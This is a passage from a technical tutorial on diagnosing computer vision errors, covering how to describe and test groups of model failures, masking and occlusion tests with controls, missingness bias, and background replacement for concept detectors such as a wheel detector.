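Suppose a search returns 20 photographs in which the wheel detector missed a wheel, and 16 of them show a car behind railings. An engineer writes "misses wheels behind railings". This description is more useful than a folder of images, because people can use it to collect more photographs of railings or to warn users. But it covers every wheel behind railings, and the engineer has looked only at wheels the detector missed.

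Many of the misses may involve railings only because the test photographs come from a city full of them, even though the miss rate behind railings is no higher than elsewhere. If the rate is higher, the description may still be wrong. Where railings run along a canal and the photographer stood on the opposite bank, the wheels are also small, and their size may be causing the misses. "Railings" is too narrow a description if hedges cause just as many misses, and too broad if only closely spaced bars cause them.

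Reasonable descriptions of a group of errors often turn out to be wrong. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) collected new images that fitted "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", an automatic caption for a group of errors by an image classifier. The classifier failed on only 10% of them. Zhang and colleagues rejected the hypothesis "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently as cars fitted the description better.

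A person or a program can write the description. In *Clarify* (2024), people look at a model's mistakes and complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". An image-text model then selects the images that match the phrase, so the person can see whether the phrase separates errors from correct answers. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two patterns that a description might name. A "missing" association is one the model never learned, such as black fur with cats. A "misleading" association connects a pattern with the wrong class, such as grass with dogs, so the model labels a cat on grass as a dog. In a wheel detector, missing associations would produce misses and misleading ones would produce false alarms.

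### Using the model's own concepts as the vocabulary

A concept bottleneck model computes its final answer from named concepts. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti and colleagues use those concepts to group and describe the model's errors. They object to using captions from a separate image-text model because that model did not contribute to the answer. For one group of women whom a model had classified as men, two caption-based methods gave the explanations "native" and "man".

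CB-SLICE takes held-out images with a wrong final answer and first selects the concepts that most affect that answer. For each concept in an image, it calculates

score = (1 − c) × KL(y₀ ‖ y) + c × KL(y₁ ‖ y)

Here c is the model's probability that the concept is present, and y is its list of probabilities for the final classes. y₀ and y₁ are the lists it gives when someone sets the concept to absent or present. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another:

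KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model gives two bird species probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives "red belly" a probability of 0.7. With the concept set to present, the species probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. With it set to absent, they become 0.2 and 0.8. Then

KL(y₁ ‖ y) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092

KL(y₀ ‖ y) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.335

score ≈ 0.3 × 0.335 + 0.7 × 0.092 ≈ 0.16

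The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural. A concept that has no effect on the species would score 0.

The formula comes from *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to decide which concepts an expert should correct first. Nobody knows the expert's answer in advance, so the formula weights each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it. It takes little computation, because only the small final part of the model has to run again for each concept.

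That weighting is less suitable for finding the causes of errors. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to a red belly that isn't there, and its species probabilities are therefore almost 0.8 and 0.2. Correcting the concept would reverse the answer, but the formula gives this correction a weight of only 0.01, so the score is about 0.008, a twentieth of the score in the first example. Class-level labels tend to produce this kind of confident mistake. CB-SLICE may still select "red belly" if the other concepts score lower, because the scores only rank concepts against each other, but it favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence.

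CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It converts each probability c for those concepts to a logit, ln(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 at c = 0.5 and 4.6 at c = 0.99. It then clusters the misclassified images by these logits. Like Domino, it uses a mixture model, but it adds two terms that favour groups whose members share the same true concept labels and the same predicted ones. A typical group might be birds labelled small that the model predicts to be medium-sized.

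CB-SLICE names a group by applying the same formula to group membership instead of the final answer. It sets each concept to present and then to absent, and calculates how much the image's probability of belonging to the group changes. The concepts with the largest average effect become the group's keywords. Each keyword comes with the model's output for that concept, present or absent, which one can compare with the labels to see whether the model got the concept wrong.

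### Results on known groups

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with groups that were known to cause errors:

- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds are on water, so models do badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.
- CelebA consists of portraits, which the model sorts into men and women. One of the difficult groups is blond men.
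- MetaShift has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, so the difficult groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
- MNIST-Sum consists of pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, which the model has to add. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the (1,1) pairs red and made (2,2) pairs rare.

They compared it with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight, k-means clustering and HiBug2, which looks for combinations of up to three concepts where accuracy is low. The table gives results for bottleneck models whose concept detectors were trained before the final layer. "Top ten" is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belonged to the known group, and "whole group" is the same share for all its images.

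| Dataset | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Top ten, best competitor | Whole group, CB-SLICE | Whole group, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% (Domino) | 70% | 25% (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% (Domino) | 66% | 51% (HiBug2) |
| MetaShift | 82% | 83% (GEORGE) | 76% | 69% (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 95% | 50% (HiBug2) | 90% | 56% (HiBug2) |

The gap between CB-SLICE and its competitors for whole groups on Waterbirds is large partly because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, while its competitors must also handle correctly classified ones. From the accuracies and image counts that Konforti and colleagues report, the model misclassified about 31 landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Simply listing the misclassified birds of each kind would therefore give shares of about 90% and 27%, or almost 60% on average, which is much closer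 to CB-SLICE's 70% than any competitor came.

In one Waterbirds group, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds, and the main keywords were about size. The model had output "medium size" for birds without that label. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, including all of those on a lake background. The errors occur when a landbird is on water and the model also gets its size wrong. The description "landbirds on water" is incomplete, because the model classifies about 80% of such birds correctly.

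This identifies which concept output failed, but it doesn't explain why the model got the size wrong. Medium size and water go together in the training images, so the size detector may be using water as a proxy for size. Testing this would require changing the background and seeing whether the size output changes.

In one MNIST-Sum group, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. The keywords included both "2 on the right" and the absence of "3 on the right", so the model had confused the digits rather than failed to recognise either. In other groups, every keyword was correct but the final answer was wrong. For (1,1) pairs that were not red, the model recognised both digits but added them incorrectly because the final layer had been trained on few such pairs. Someone investigating these errors can collect more examples of the rare combination without changing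 the concept detectors.

### Errors that the keywords can't describe

CB-SLICE finds a concept error only if the final answer is also wrong. If a model misses a cardinal's red belly but recognises the species from its other concepts, the method leaves the photograph out of its analysis. This is a serious gap for anyone studying the belly detector. One could cluster all the images on which the detector's output differs from the label, whatever the final answer, but Konforti and colleagues did not test this change to the method.

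The method also needs concept labels, and may work less well if they are noisy or incomplete. Its keywords can only be concepts that the model already predicts. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added four background types to the usual 112 bird concepts, and on MNIST-Sum they added "red". The vocabulary therefore already included the words needed to describe the planted groups.

Occlusion usually isn't one of the concepts a model is trained to predict. If leaves cover the bellies in a group of photographs, CB-SLICE might return "no red belly", which describes the model's output rather than the leaves. It can return "belly hidden" only if someone has labelled that concept and the model has learned to predict it. It takes less work to record visibility by hand for the images in each group and compare it with the rest of the test set.

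Finally, CB-SLICE's groups contain only errors, so the keywords are a hypothesis to test on all the images that fit them.

### How often people describe a group correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can tell from a group of errors where a model does badly. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and a random draw from the missed objects each supplied four groups per kind of object, for 60 in total.

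The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at up to 20 images with the misses outlined in red, wrote a description of where the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted it. Three people described each group, giving 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each of the 180 descriptions, and found at least 15 images for 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the same object. By this standard, 51% of the descriptions were correct.

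| Source of the group | Descriptions that were correct | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant. People also found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random ones. This ease was misleading for PlaneSpot, because half the descriptions of its groups were still wrong.

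In the groups found by the two search methods, the number of images that fit a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. A group can therefore look convincing without revealing a weakness. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the search methods look for errors and leave out the correct answers that would give a fair picture.

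People also described the same group differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. Asking a second person to describe a group is therefore an easy way to get alternative hypotheses.

The study was small, and its figures depend on the method of finding test images. With two other ways of choosing images and comparing accuracy, 37% or 68% of descriptions were correct instead of 51%. The order of the three sources stayed the same each time, and fit was still unrelated to correctness.

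### Testing a description on new images

The study suggests testing a description by writing it as a rule, collecting new images that fit the rule and near matches that don't, and measuring the error rate on each set. This test can be used on any description, whether a person or a program wrote it.

The rule should let two people agree on whether an image fits. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. For "wheels behind railings", the rule might require at least two bars to cross the wheel, with some tyre or rim visible between them. The rule should also include relations between objects. Zhang and colleagues found that separate tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" could not express "bicycle partially occluded by a person". When they gave extra weight to training images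 that matched this description, a detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6.

Near matches should differ from the fitting images in one respect, and different near matches test different parts of the description. Suppose the engineer collects 60 new photographs of each of the following kinds, with wheels of similar size:

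| New photographs | Wheels missed |
|---|---|
| Railings in front of the wheel | 24 (40%) |
| Railings behind the car | 6 (10%) |
| A hedge covering as much of the wheel as the railings do | 22 (37%) |

The first two rows differ by 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 44 points, so the detector has trouble when railings are in front. Railings elsewhere in the scene don't seem to matter. But the third row shows that a hedge is about as harmful, so "misses partly covered wheels" is a better description than the original. Because the engineer chose this new description after seeing the results, it needs to be tested on another set of images.

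As with the original labels, whoever decides which photographs fit the description should not see the detector's answers. The photographs that fit and the near matches should also come from the same kind of search. Johnson and colleagues used an image-text model to find photographs and suspected that it favoured clear, unobstructed views. Their network recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that the model ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A search for "wheel behind railings" may likewise return cars whose wheels are mostly visible. Comparing the detector's results on those photographs with its results on an ordinary test set could then hide a real weakness.

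Gao and colleagues built this kind of testing into a tool, AdaVision. A user describes a group of images, the tool retrieves matches from a collection of five billion, and the user marks the model's answers as right or wrong. The tool then finds more images similar to the failures, and the user can revise the description. One group of users found that a commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

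In a separate comparison on six kinds of object, Gao and colleagues collected new images for 30 descriptions from AdaVision and 30 from each of two versions of Domino with automatic captions. A strong image classifier failed on 28% of the images that fitted AdaVision's descriptions and on 7% to 9% of those that fitted the captions. It failed on about 1% of images found using only the object's name, so the captions carried some information. However, Gao and colleagues had already excluded captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, which were 62% of those from one version and 33% from the other.

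A program can also propose a description, test it and revise it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed a feature that a vision model might rely on. An image generator then produced pictures of the same kind of object with and without the feature. If the vision model's scores for the two sets were too similar, the language model revised its proposal. In one case, its first conclusion was that a vision model recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", but the highest-scoring pictures turned out to show children interacting with the bears.

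Li and colleagues tested this on models in which they had planted such dependencies. The program found both features in 80% of cases when the model needed them together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it tended to stop after finding one. They also warn that the generator may draw rare scenes badly and that the language model may favour familiar explanations. If the prompt describes a partly hidden wheel, a person should check that the generated picture shows one.

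As with groups, when many descriptions are tested, some will pass by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) addresses this for language models by comparing candidate descriptions of errors with decoys. A simple version for the wheel detector is to shuffle the "fits" and "does not fit" labels many times and measure the gaps that arise by chance. With 20 candidate descriptions, one records the largest of the 20 gaps after each shuffle, and a real gap should exceed nearly all of these recorded values.

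A description that passes the check can predict where the detector will fail but may still be wrong about the cause, since new photographs of railings can have the same dim light or camera angle as the old ones. Masking or editing the railing in a single photograph avoids this problem because the rest of the scene stays the same.

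## Confirming a cause by masking and editing images

A wheel detector may miss more wheels behind hedges than in the open for reasons other than the hedges. Partly hidden objects also tend to be smaller, farther away and in busier scenes, and no collection of photographs balances all of these factors. To test one factor separately, an experimenter can change only that factor in a photograph and compare the detector's scores before and after.

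These properties are strongly linked in driving data. In the KITTI street scenes that *Occlusion for Free* (2026) uses, people were partly hidden in 23% of pedestrian detections 5 to 10 metres from the camera and 46% of those beyond 20 metres. In *Synscapes* (2018), a set of computer-generated street scenes, a person 10 metres away with 80% of the body hidden was as hard to detect as a fully visible person more than 50 metres away. Beyond 40 metres, occlusion did not affect how well the detector found people. A miss in a distant, cluttered scene is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

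### The sliding-square test

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but left a ball in view, the classifier predicted "tennis ball".

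The same test works on a concept detector:

1. Run the original photograph through the network and record the detector's score.
2. Put a grey square in one corner, run the photograph again and record the new score.
3. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has covered every part of the image.
4. At each position, plot the original score minus the new one.

A large positive value means the covered region was raising the score, and a negative value means the region was lowering it. The three-weight detector from the first section had a weight of −1 on foliage, so covering part of the hedge could raise its score for "wheel".

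*Grad-CAM* (2016) compares masking squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. In a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a 35-pixel square that moves 7 pixels at a time has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and the network must run once for each. A small square can fail to reveal that the network depends on a large part, because enough of the part stays visible wherever the square is.

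Plotting the score is better than plotting a probability. If covering a region lowers a logistic probe's score from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. That region would look almost irrelevant on a map of probabilities, although covering it halved the score.

The test should include the detector's output as well as the activity of a unit, because a strongly active unit may have little influence on the result. In one of the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus used, the most active unit in a late layer responded to text on the side of a car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

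### What the maps of train drawings showed

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite applied the sliding-square test to 12 of the small networks they had trained to read concepts from the activations of networks that sort trains. They tested four of these detectors for each sorting network and made 1,200 maps over 100 images.

Three of the maps match the definitions of the concepts closely:

- A detector for "has a passenger car" gave a lower output when the square covered the only wagon with a circle inside.
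- "Freight train" requires at least two freight wagons. The drawing had exactly two, and covering either of them changed the output.
- "Has a long wagon" requires only one. The drawing had two long wagons, and the output fell only when the square partly covered both.

The third map shows a problem that can also occur with real photographs. If two of a car's wheels are visible and the detector needs only one, covering a single wheel may have no effect, and someone could wrongly conclude that the detector ignores wheels. To avoid this, the mask has to cover every visible example of the concept.

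De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite inspected the maps and could explain them from the concept's definition in 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the detectors mostly responded to the relevant wagons. If the detectors had relied on the background or the locomotive, the maps would have shown it in many images.

But the two researchers knew which concept each map belonged to, and people easily find explanations for a pattern when they know what it should show. The researchers report no comparison with maps from the wrong detector, so it is unclear how many of those would also have seemed understandable. A stricter test would mix maps from several detectors and ask someone who doesn't know which detector produced each map to match it to a concept.

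The 12 detectors were also among the most accurate, since de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had picked the four best relevant concepts for each network, so the 94% may not apply to a detector that makes many errors. A map also can't separate features that the square covers together. If the square hides a whole wagon, the detector could be responding to the circle, the walls or both. The training drawings had pixels deliberately removed as noise, which may have made the networks unusually tolerant of a grey patch.

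### A controlled comparison

Any patch can change a score, whatever it covers. In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus used random patches for comparison. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently this changed the network's activations. Lower values mean more consistent changes. In one late layer, the values were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random patches. Two layers later, the value was 0.073 for random patches and 0.068 or 0.069 for the face parts, a difference well within the margin of error.

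For a concept detector, a controlled test compares three masks of the same shape and area:

1. Choose photographs that show the concept clearly and in which the detector finds it. Mark the region of the concept's part, such as the wheels.
2. Cover the part and record the score. This is the target mask.
3. Cover random regions that don't touch the part, and average the scores over perhaps ten positions. These are control masks.
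4. Cover an unrelated part of the same object, such as a door. A random region may be plain sky, and this second control shows whether covering any piece of a car lowers the score.
5. Subtract the drop under the random masks from the drop under the target mask.
6. Repeat with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the part covered, with controls that shrink to match.

Levels that match the groups in existing test sets are a sensible choice. Pedestrian benchmarks often have one group with up to 35% of the person hidden and another with 35% to 75% hidden, according to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). Annotators estimate those percentages, whereas a mask covers a known percentage of a part that was fully visible.

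Suppose the car on open tarmac has its original score of 1.5, and the masks give these scores:

| Share of the wheels covered | Mask on the wheels | Random masks | Mask on the door | Effect of covering the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 75% | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | −1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Fully covering the wheels lowers the score by 2.6. Random masks of the same size lower it by 0.7, so the wheels themselves account for the other 1.9. Covering the door lowers the score no more than a random mask does, so the detector is responding to wheels rather than to car parts in general.

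In the third row, the detector's answer has changed to "no". But random masks of that size lower the score by 0.5, and adding this back to −0.4 gives 0.1, which is just above the threshold. The detector might have detected the wheels if something more familiar than a grey patch had covered them. This correction is approximate because it assumes that a patch lowers the score by the same amount wherever it is placed.

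A detector that uses the road as a proxy for wheels might still score 0.6 with the wheels fully covered, compared with 0.8 under random masks. A mask of equal area on the strip of road below the car might reduce the score to −0.7. Relative to the random masks, covering the wheels then lowers the score by 0.2, while covering the road lowers it by 1.5. In the bird photographs mentioned earlier, the head was a similar proxy for many other parts.

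The test needs more than one photograph, but fewer than a survey of errors does, because each photograph is compared with an altered copy of itself. Suppose the effect of full covering averages 1.6 over 40 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% interval for the mean effect is then 1.6 ± 1.96 × 0.9/√40, or about 1.3 to 1.9.

The last step is to compare the result with the original errors. If the detector misses 15% of wheels when half of each is covered, but 40% of similar wheels behind real hedges, then lost wheel pixels explain only some of the misses. The leaves or the poor light near hedges may explain the rest.

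### A grey patch is not a neutral absence

Masking part of a photograph replaces it with other pixels, which the network still has to process. A flat grey or black rectangle may never have appeared in its training images.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how ResNet-50 classifies images with parts blacked out. They covered the most important, least important or random regions of a photograph of a flatworm. Each version was misclassified, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A pattern of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Across many photographs, blacking out a random half of each image shifted the predictions towards a few such classes, including "maze" and "carton". With only a quarter of the image covered, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

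This can make a test of importance worthless. Jain and colleagues used a standard tool to rank the regions of each image by importance, then blacked out the top regions. On ResNet-50, blacking out random regions changed the answers about as quickly. Rankings made with eight different patch colours also agreed with each other hardly more than random rankings would.

Masking a concept detector's input is most misleading when the mask always pushes the answer in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. After they black out patches elsewhere in the scan, it answers "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. If masking shifts a wheel detector towards "no" in the same way, occlusion will seem to cause misses whichever part of the image is masked.

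They measure the shift by comparing how often each answer occurs with and without masks:

shift = Σ (share with masks) × ln(share with masks / share without masks)

Suppose a wheel detector detects wheels in 80% of a set of photographs, and in 60% after random masking that leaves the wheels visible. The shift is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. It would be 0 if the masks had no effect on the detector, but a shift of 0 doesn't prove they had none, because equal numbers of detections gained and lost also give 0.

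Sridhar and colleagues correct the shift without changing the network. They fit a linear adjustment to its outputs on masked images so that they match its outputs on the originals. A detector with a single score would need only a new scale and offset. They recommend a separate adjustment for each share of the image covered, because larger masks cause more bias. For the wheel detector, the adjustment should be fitted only on images with control masks. If the fitting images included covered wheels, the adjustment would push the detector toward a positive output even when no wheel is visible.

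A vision transformer can leave a region out altogether because it splits an image into patches. Jain and colleagues dropped the patches they wanted to remove, and the transformer's answer mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one. Using a vision transformer is not enough by itself, since the tumour classifier was also one, but its patches were replaced with black ones instead of dropped. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches reduced the bias, but retraining produces a different network from the one whose errors need explaining.

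### What to put over the part

The most direct test of "hedges cause misses" is to paste a hedge from another photograph over a wheel that was in full view. The same hedge should also be pasted over a control region of equal area, to check whether leaves lower the score wherever they appear. Adding an obstacle is safer than removing one, because an editing program that removes a real hedge has to invent the wheel behind it, and the detector then responds to that invention.

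Inpainting, in which a generative model fills a gap with plausible content, is useful for removing a possible proxy such as a headlight. It is less suitable for removing the concept itself, because a model that fills the space under a wheel arch will probably draw another wheel. The filling also depends on what the model learned in training. To check for this, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats its object removal with a second inpainting model that works on a different principle. The main result, a gap between people and 19 vision-language models in how they describe scenes, held with both models.

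An edit may also change other parts of the picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check in which a segmentation model outlines the region that should change, and the edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside the outline and very little outside it. For a few dozen photographs, a person can do this by viewing the difference between the original and edited versions.

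A mask's outline can also reveal what it hides. A round grey patch under a car still looks rather like a wheel. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) measures how much a classifier relies on the outline by comparing masks that follow an object's outline with "broken" masks, whose shape carries little information. The classifier relied on the outline least with layer masking, which suppresses the covered region inside the network as well as in the image. A mask's position can be just as revealing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that if masks fall on the left for one class and on the right for another, a classifier retrained on masked images can learn the class from mask position alone. A rectangular mask doesn't reveal the wheel's outline, but it hides some of the surrounding bodywork, which is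 another reason to give the control masks the same shape.

Sometimes it makes more sense to alter a feature than to cover it. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests segmentation models with edits to an object's surface pattern, surroundings or material that leave the object's region recognisable. For the wheel detector, one could change the tarmac to grass and leave the car unchanged. Whatever the method, two or three different fills are better than one, because a drop that appears with a pasted hedge, a grey box and a blurred patch is unlikely to be caused by any one of them.

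### Replacing the background

Testing whether the background causes a failure requires changing all of it, not just masking a small region. Schwalbe and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, put them on new backgrounds and tested how well concept detectors still located them.

The experiments used 20 concepts from one image collection and 50 from another, including animals, vehicles and furniture. The seven networks were five image classifiers and two object detectors. Four were purely convolutional, two were transformers and one combined the two designs. The concept detectors were linear rules applied at every location, as in Net2Vec. One version trained a single set of weights on all the images of a concept, and the other trained separate weights for each image and then averaged them.

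There were three ways to replace a background:

- Paste the object onto a photograph of a real scene.
- Divide the background into eight irregular cells and fill them with pieces of different scenes.
- Paste the object onto a scene from an image generator, such as a desert or a jungle.

For the main test, they used real scenes in ten groups, among them roads, fields, snow and engine rooms ("machinery"). They measured the overlap (IoU) between the detector's map and the object's true outline, then compared each group with the average over arbitrary backgrounds. These are some of the changes for the detectors with a single set of weights, averaged over the seven networks:

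| Concept | Road | Machinery | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | −10.9% | −37.9% | +18.0% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −19.7% | +9.5% |
| Car | −6.8% | −27.5% | +10.9% |
| Red fox | −0.9% | −15.4% | +3.5% |
| Cow | +0.2% | −17.9% | +8.8% |
| Wild boar | +0.7% | −12.3% | +6.1% |

Road scenes lowered the overlap for 15 of the 20 concepts in the first collection and 40 of the 50 in the second, but the average loss was only about 2.5%, which would turn an overlap of 0.45 into 0.44. Schwalbe and colleagues call this result alarming because a driving system has to recognise things on roads. Their main worry was animals on roads, but the change was tiny for the animals in the table. Machinery lowered the overlap far more, perhaps because it is full of strong textures.

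The results for cars and street signs are surprising, since both usually appear on or near roads. If the detectors used the road as evidence for a car, a road background should have helped. Some road scenes may have already contained cars, and a detector that marked them correctly would have scored lower. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds in which a classifier ranked the concept among its five best guesses. They acknowledge that this filter makes mistakes, but don't think those mistakes can fully explain the drops for street signs, streetcars and trains.

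#### Deciding whether the detector or the network is to blame

The new detectors did clearly better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. So a good part of the bias came from the training examples, and retraining, which takes little compute, removed that part. The gains were consistently large for cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per object brought no improvement over using one. The pattern was similar in early, middle and late layers, so testing a single late layer should usually be enough.

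The other half of the argument, that a remaining drop comes from the network, is weaker because the drop could also come from an unlabelled object in the background, the cut edges of the pasted object, or a background too cluttered for any method to handle well. A linear detector may also be unable to use information that the activations contain. Before attributing the drop to the network, one should check whether it persists with a nonlinear detector and with backgrounds that a person has inspected.

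A test of a wheel detector also depends on whether the pasted object is the wheel or the whole car. Pasting whole cars onto random scenes breaks the link between wheels and roads, but each wheel still appears with a headlight and a door, so a detector that relies on headlights would pass. Exposing this reliance requires cutting out the wheel and replacing the rest of the car too.

#### Checking that the edit is not the problem

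Pasted pictures look odd, and that alone might explain a drop in accuracy. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five object detectors and found that misses per image rose by between 90% and 227% when single objects were put on new natural backgrounds. To check whether the pasting was responsible, they then ranked about 36,000 objects in unedited photographs by how often that kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. The fifth of objects in the most unusual settings had 29% to 66% more misses than the middle fifth.

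The smaller effect in real photographs suggests that pasting exaggerates the problem but does not create it. Surprisingly, the fifth with the most typical settings also had 8% to 23% more misses than the middle fifth, and the pasted pictures gave a similar curve, so a familiar background does not always help. The unedited photographs alone can't establish the cause, because objects in unusual settings may also be smaller or more often hidden. But edited and unedited tests have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

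### Restoring the surroundings step by step

Replacing the whole background shows that the surroundings matter, but not how much of them matters. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) start with an object on plain grey, then reveal everything within 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 pixels of it in turn, and finally the whole image. At each step they average the network's activations over the object's region alone, so only the surroundings can change the result.

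They tested ten networks by using these averages to search about 845,000 objects for one of the same category. With only the object visible, the networks kept 28% to 67% of their full-image accuracy. Accuracy recovered gradually as the rings grew, but a thin ring hardly helped. In one count, 987 searches failed with the object alone and 984 with a ring of 5 pixels.

The result also holds for linear probes. Meivar and Avidan trained a probe on each network to sort the averaged activations into 80 categories. For the best network, the probe's accuracy fell from 91.7% with the full image to 60.5% with the object alone. For one of the weakest, it fell from 75.3% to 24.2%. The activations at an object's location therefore contain information about what lies around it. Even when a Net2Vec-style map peaks exactly on a wheel, much of its score may come from the road.

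Accuracy fell most for small objects. On average, the smallest third kept 20% of their accuracy and the largest third kept 80%. Parts such as wheels and beaks are usually smaller than whole objects, so part detectors may well depend even more on context, although the study did not test them.

A grey surround has the same drawback as a grey patch, on a larger scale. When a search failed, the object had often become more similar to objects photographed against plain backgrounds, and a third of the wrong matches were kites, which usually have plain sky behind them. So Meivar and Avidan tried other fills. A black surround gave nearly the same ranking of networks. A blurred surround raised the scores of the two best self-supervised networks by 9 to 12 percentage points, but scrambling the surrounding pixels removed this gain, even though it kept exactly the same colours. The networks had apparently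 been using the rough layout of the scene, which was still visible through the blur, so a blurred fill can leave part of a suspected proxy in place. On a different dataset, pasting objects into random real scenes lowered the accuracy of all ten networks, eight of them by at least as much as grey did.

Surroundings can be valid evidence about a small or blurred object, so a loss of accuracy in this test is not always a fault. Meivar and Avidan say that they measure dependence on context, not whether that dependence is misleading.

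The same steps can narrow down a proxy for a single detector. Suppose the wheel detector gives these scores for one photograph as the visible area grows:

| Visible area | Score |
|---|---|
| Wheel only | −0.2 |
| Wheel and 10 pixels around it | 0.1 |
| Wheel and 30 pixels around it | 1.1 |
| Wheel and 50 pixels around it | 1.3 |
| Whole photograph | 1.5 |

Most of the recovery comes between 10 and 30 pixels. In this photograph, that ring contains the lower edge of the door and a strip of road. Two more runs can separate their effects, one restoring only the door and the other only the road. If the road alone brings the score to 1.0 and the door alone leaves it at 0.2, the road is the likely proxy, and the test should be repeated with a real scene pasted in place of the grey.

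## When the detector reports a part that cannot be seen

A wheel detector that relies on the road keeps reporting wheels after a mask has covered them. Similarly, bottleneck models trained on the CUB bird photographs often report a red belly on a bird photographed from behind. That answer may be correct under the inferred-presence rule, and a birdwatcher might give it too. But many of these models would still report a red belly if the bird's brown belly were visible, whereas a birdwatcher would change the answer.

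### What 95% accuracy on concepts requires

CUB's class-level labels match the per-image answers on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a detector that reproduced the per-image answers perfectly would score about 82% against the class-level labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues trained two kinds of bottleneck model on the class-level labels, and both scored about 95%. They conclude that a model can score that far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including parts that the photograph doesn't show.

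The 95% agreement with the class-level labels is better evidence that the models overlook visible but untypical features than that they report hidden ones. In about 65% of the disagreements between the worker and the class-level label, the worker saw the concept and the label marks it as absent, as with a colour that only a minority of the species has. These cases make up nearly 12 of the 18 points of disagreement. A model that followed the class-level label on all of them and the worker on the rest would still reach almost 94%, so only the last point or so has to come from reporting concepts that the worker did not mark.

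Some disagreements also come from workers' mistakes, which a detector could avoid by responding to the bird itself. Keeping only the answers that workers marked "definitely" raises the agreement to just 84%, so hesitant answers are not the main cause of disagreement. Confident workers can be wrong too, however.

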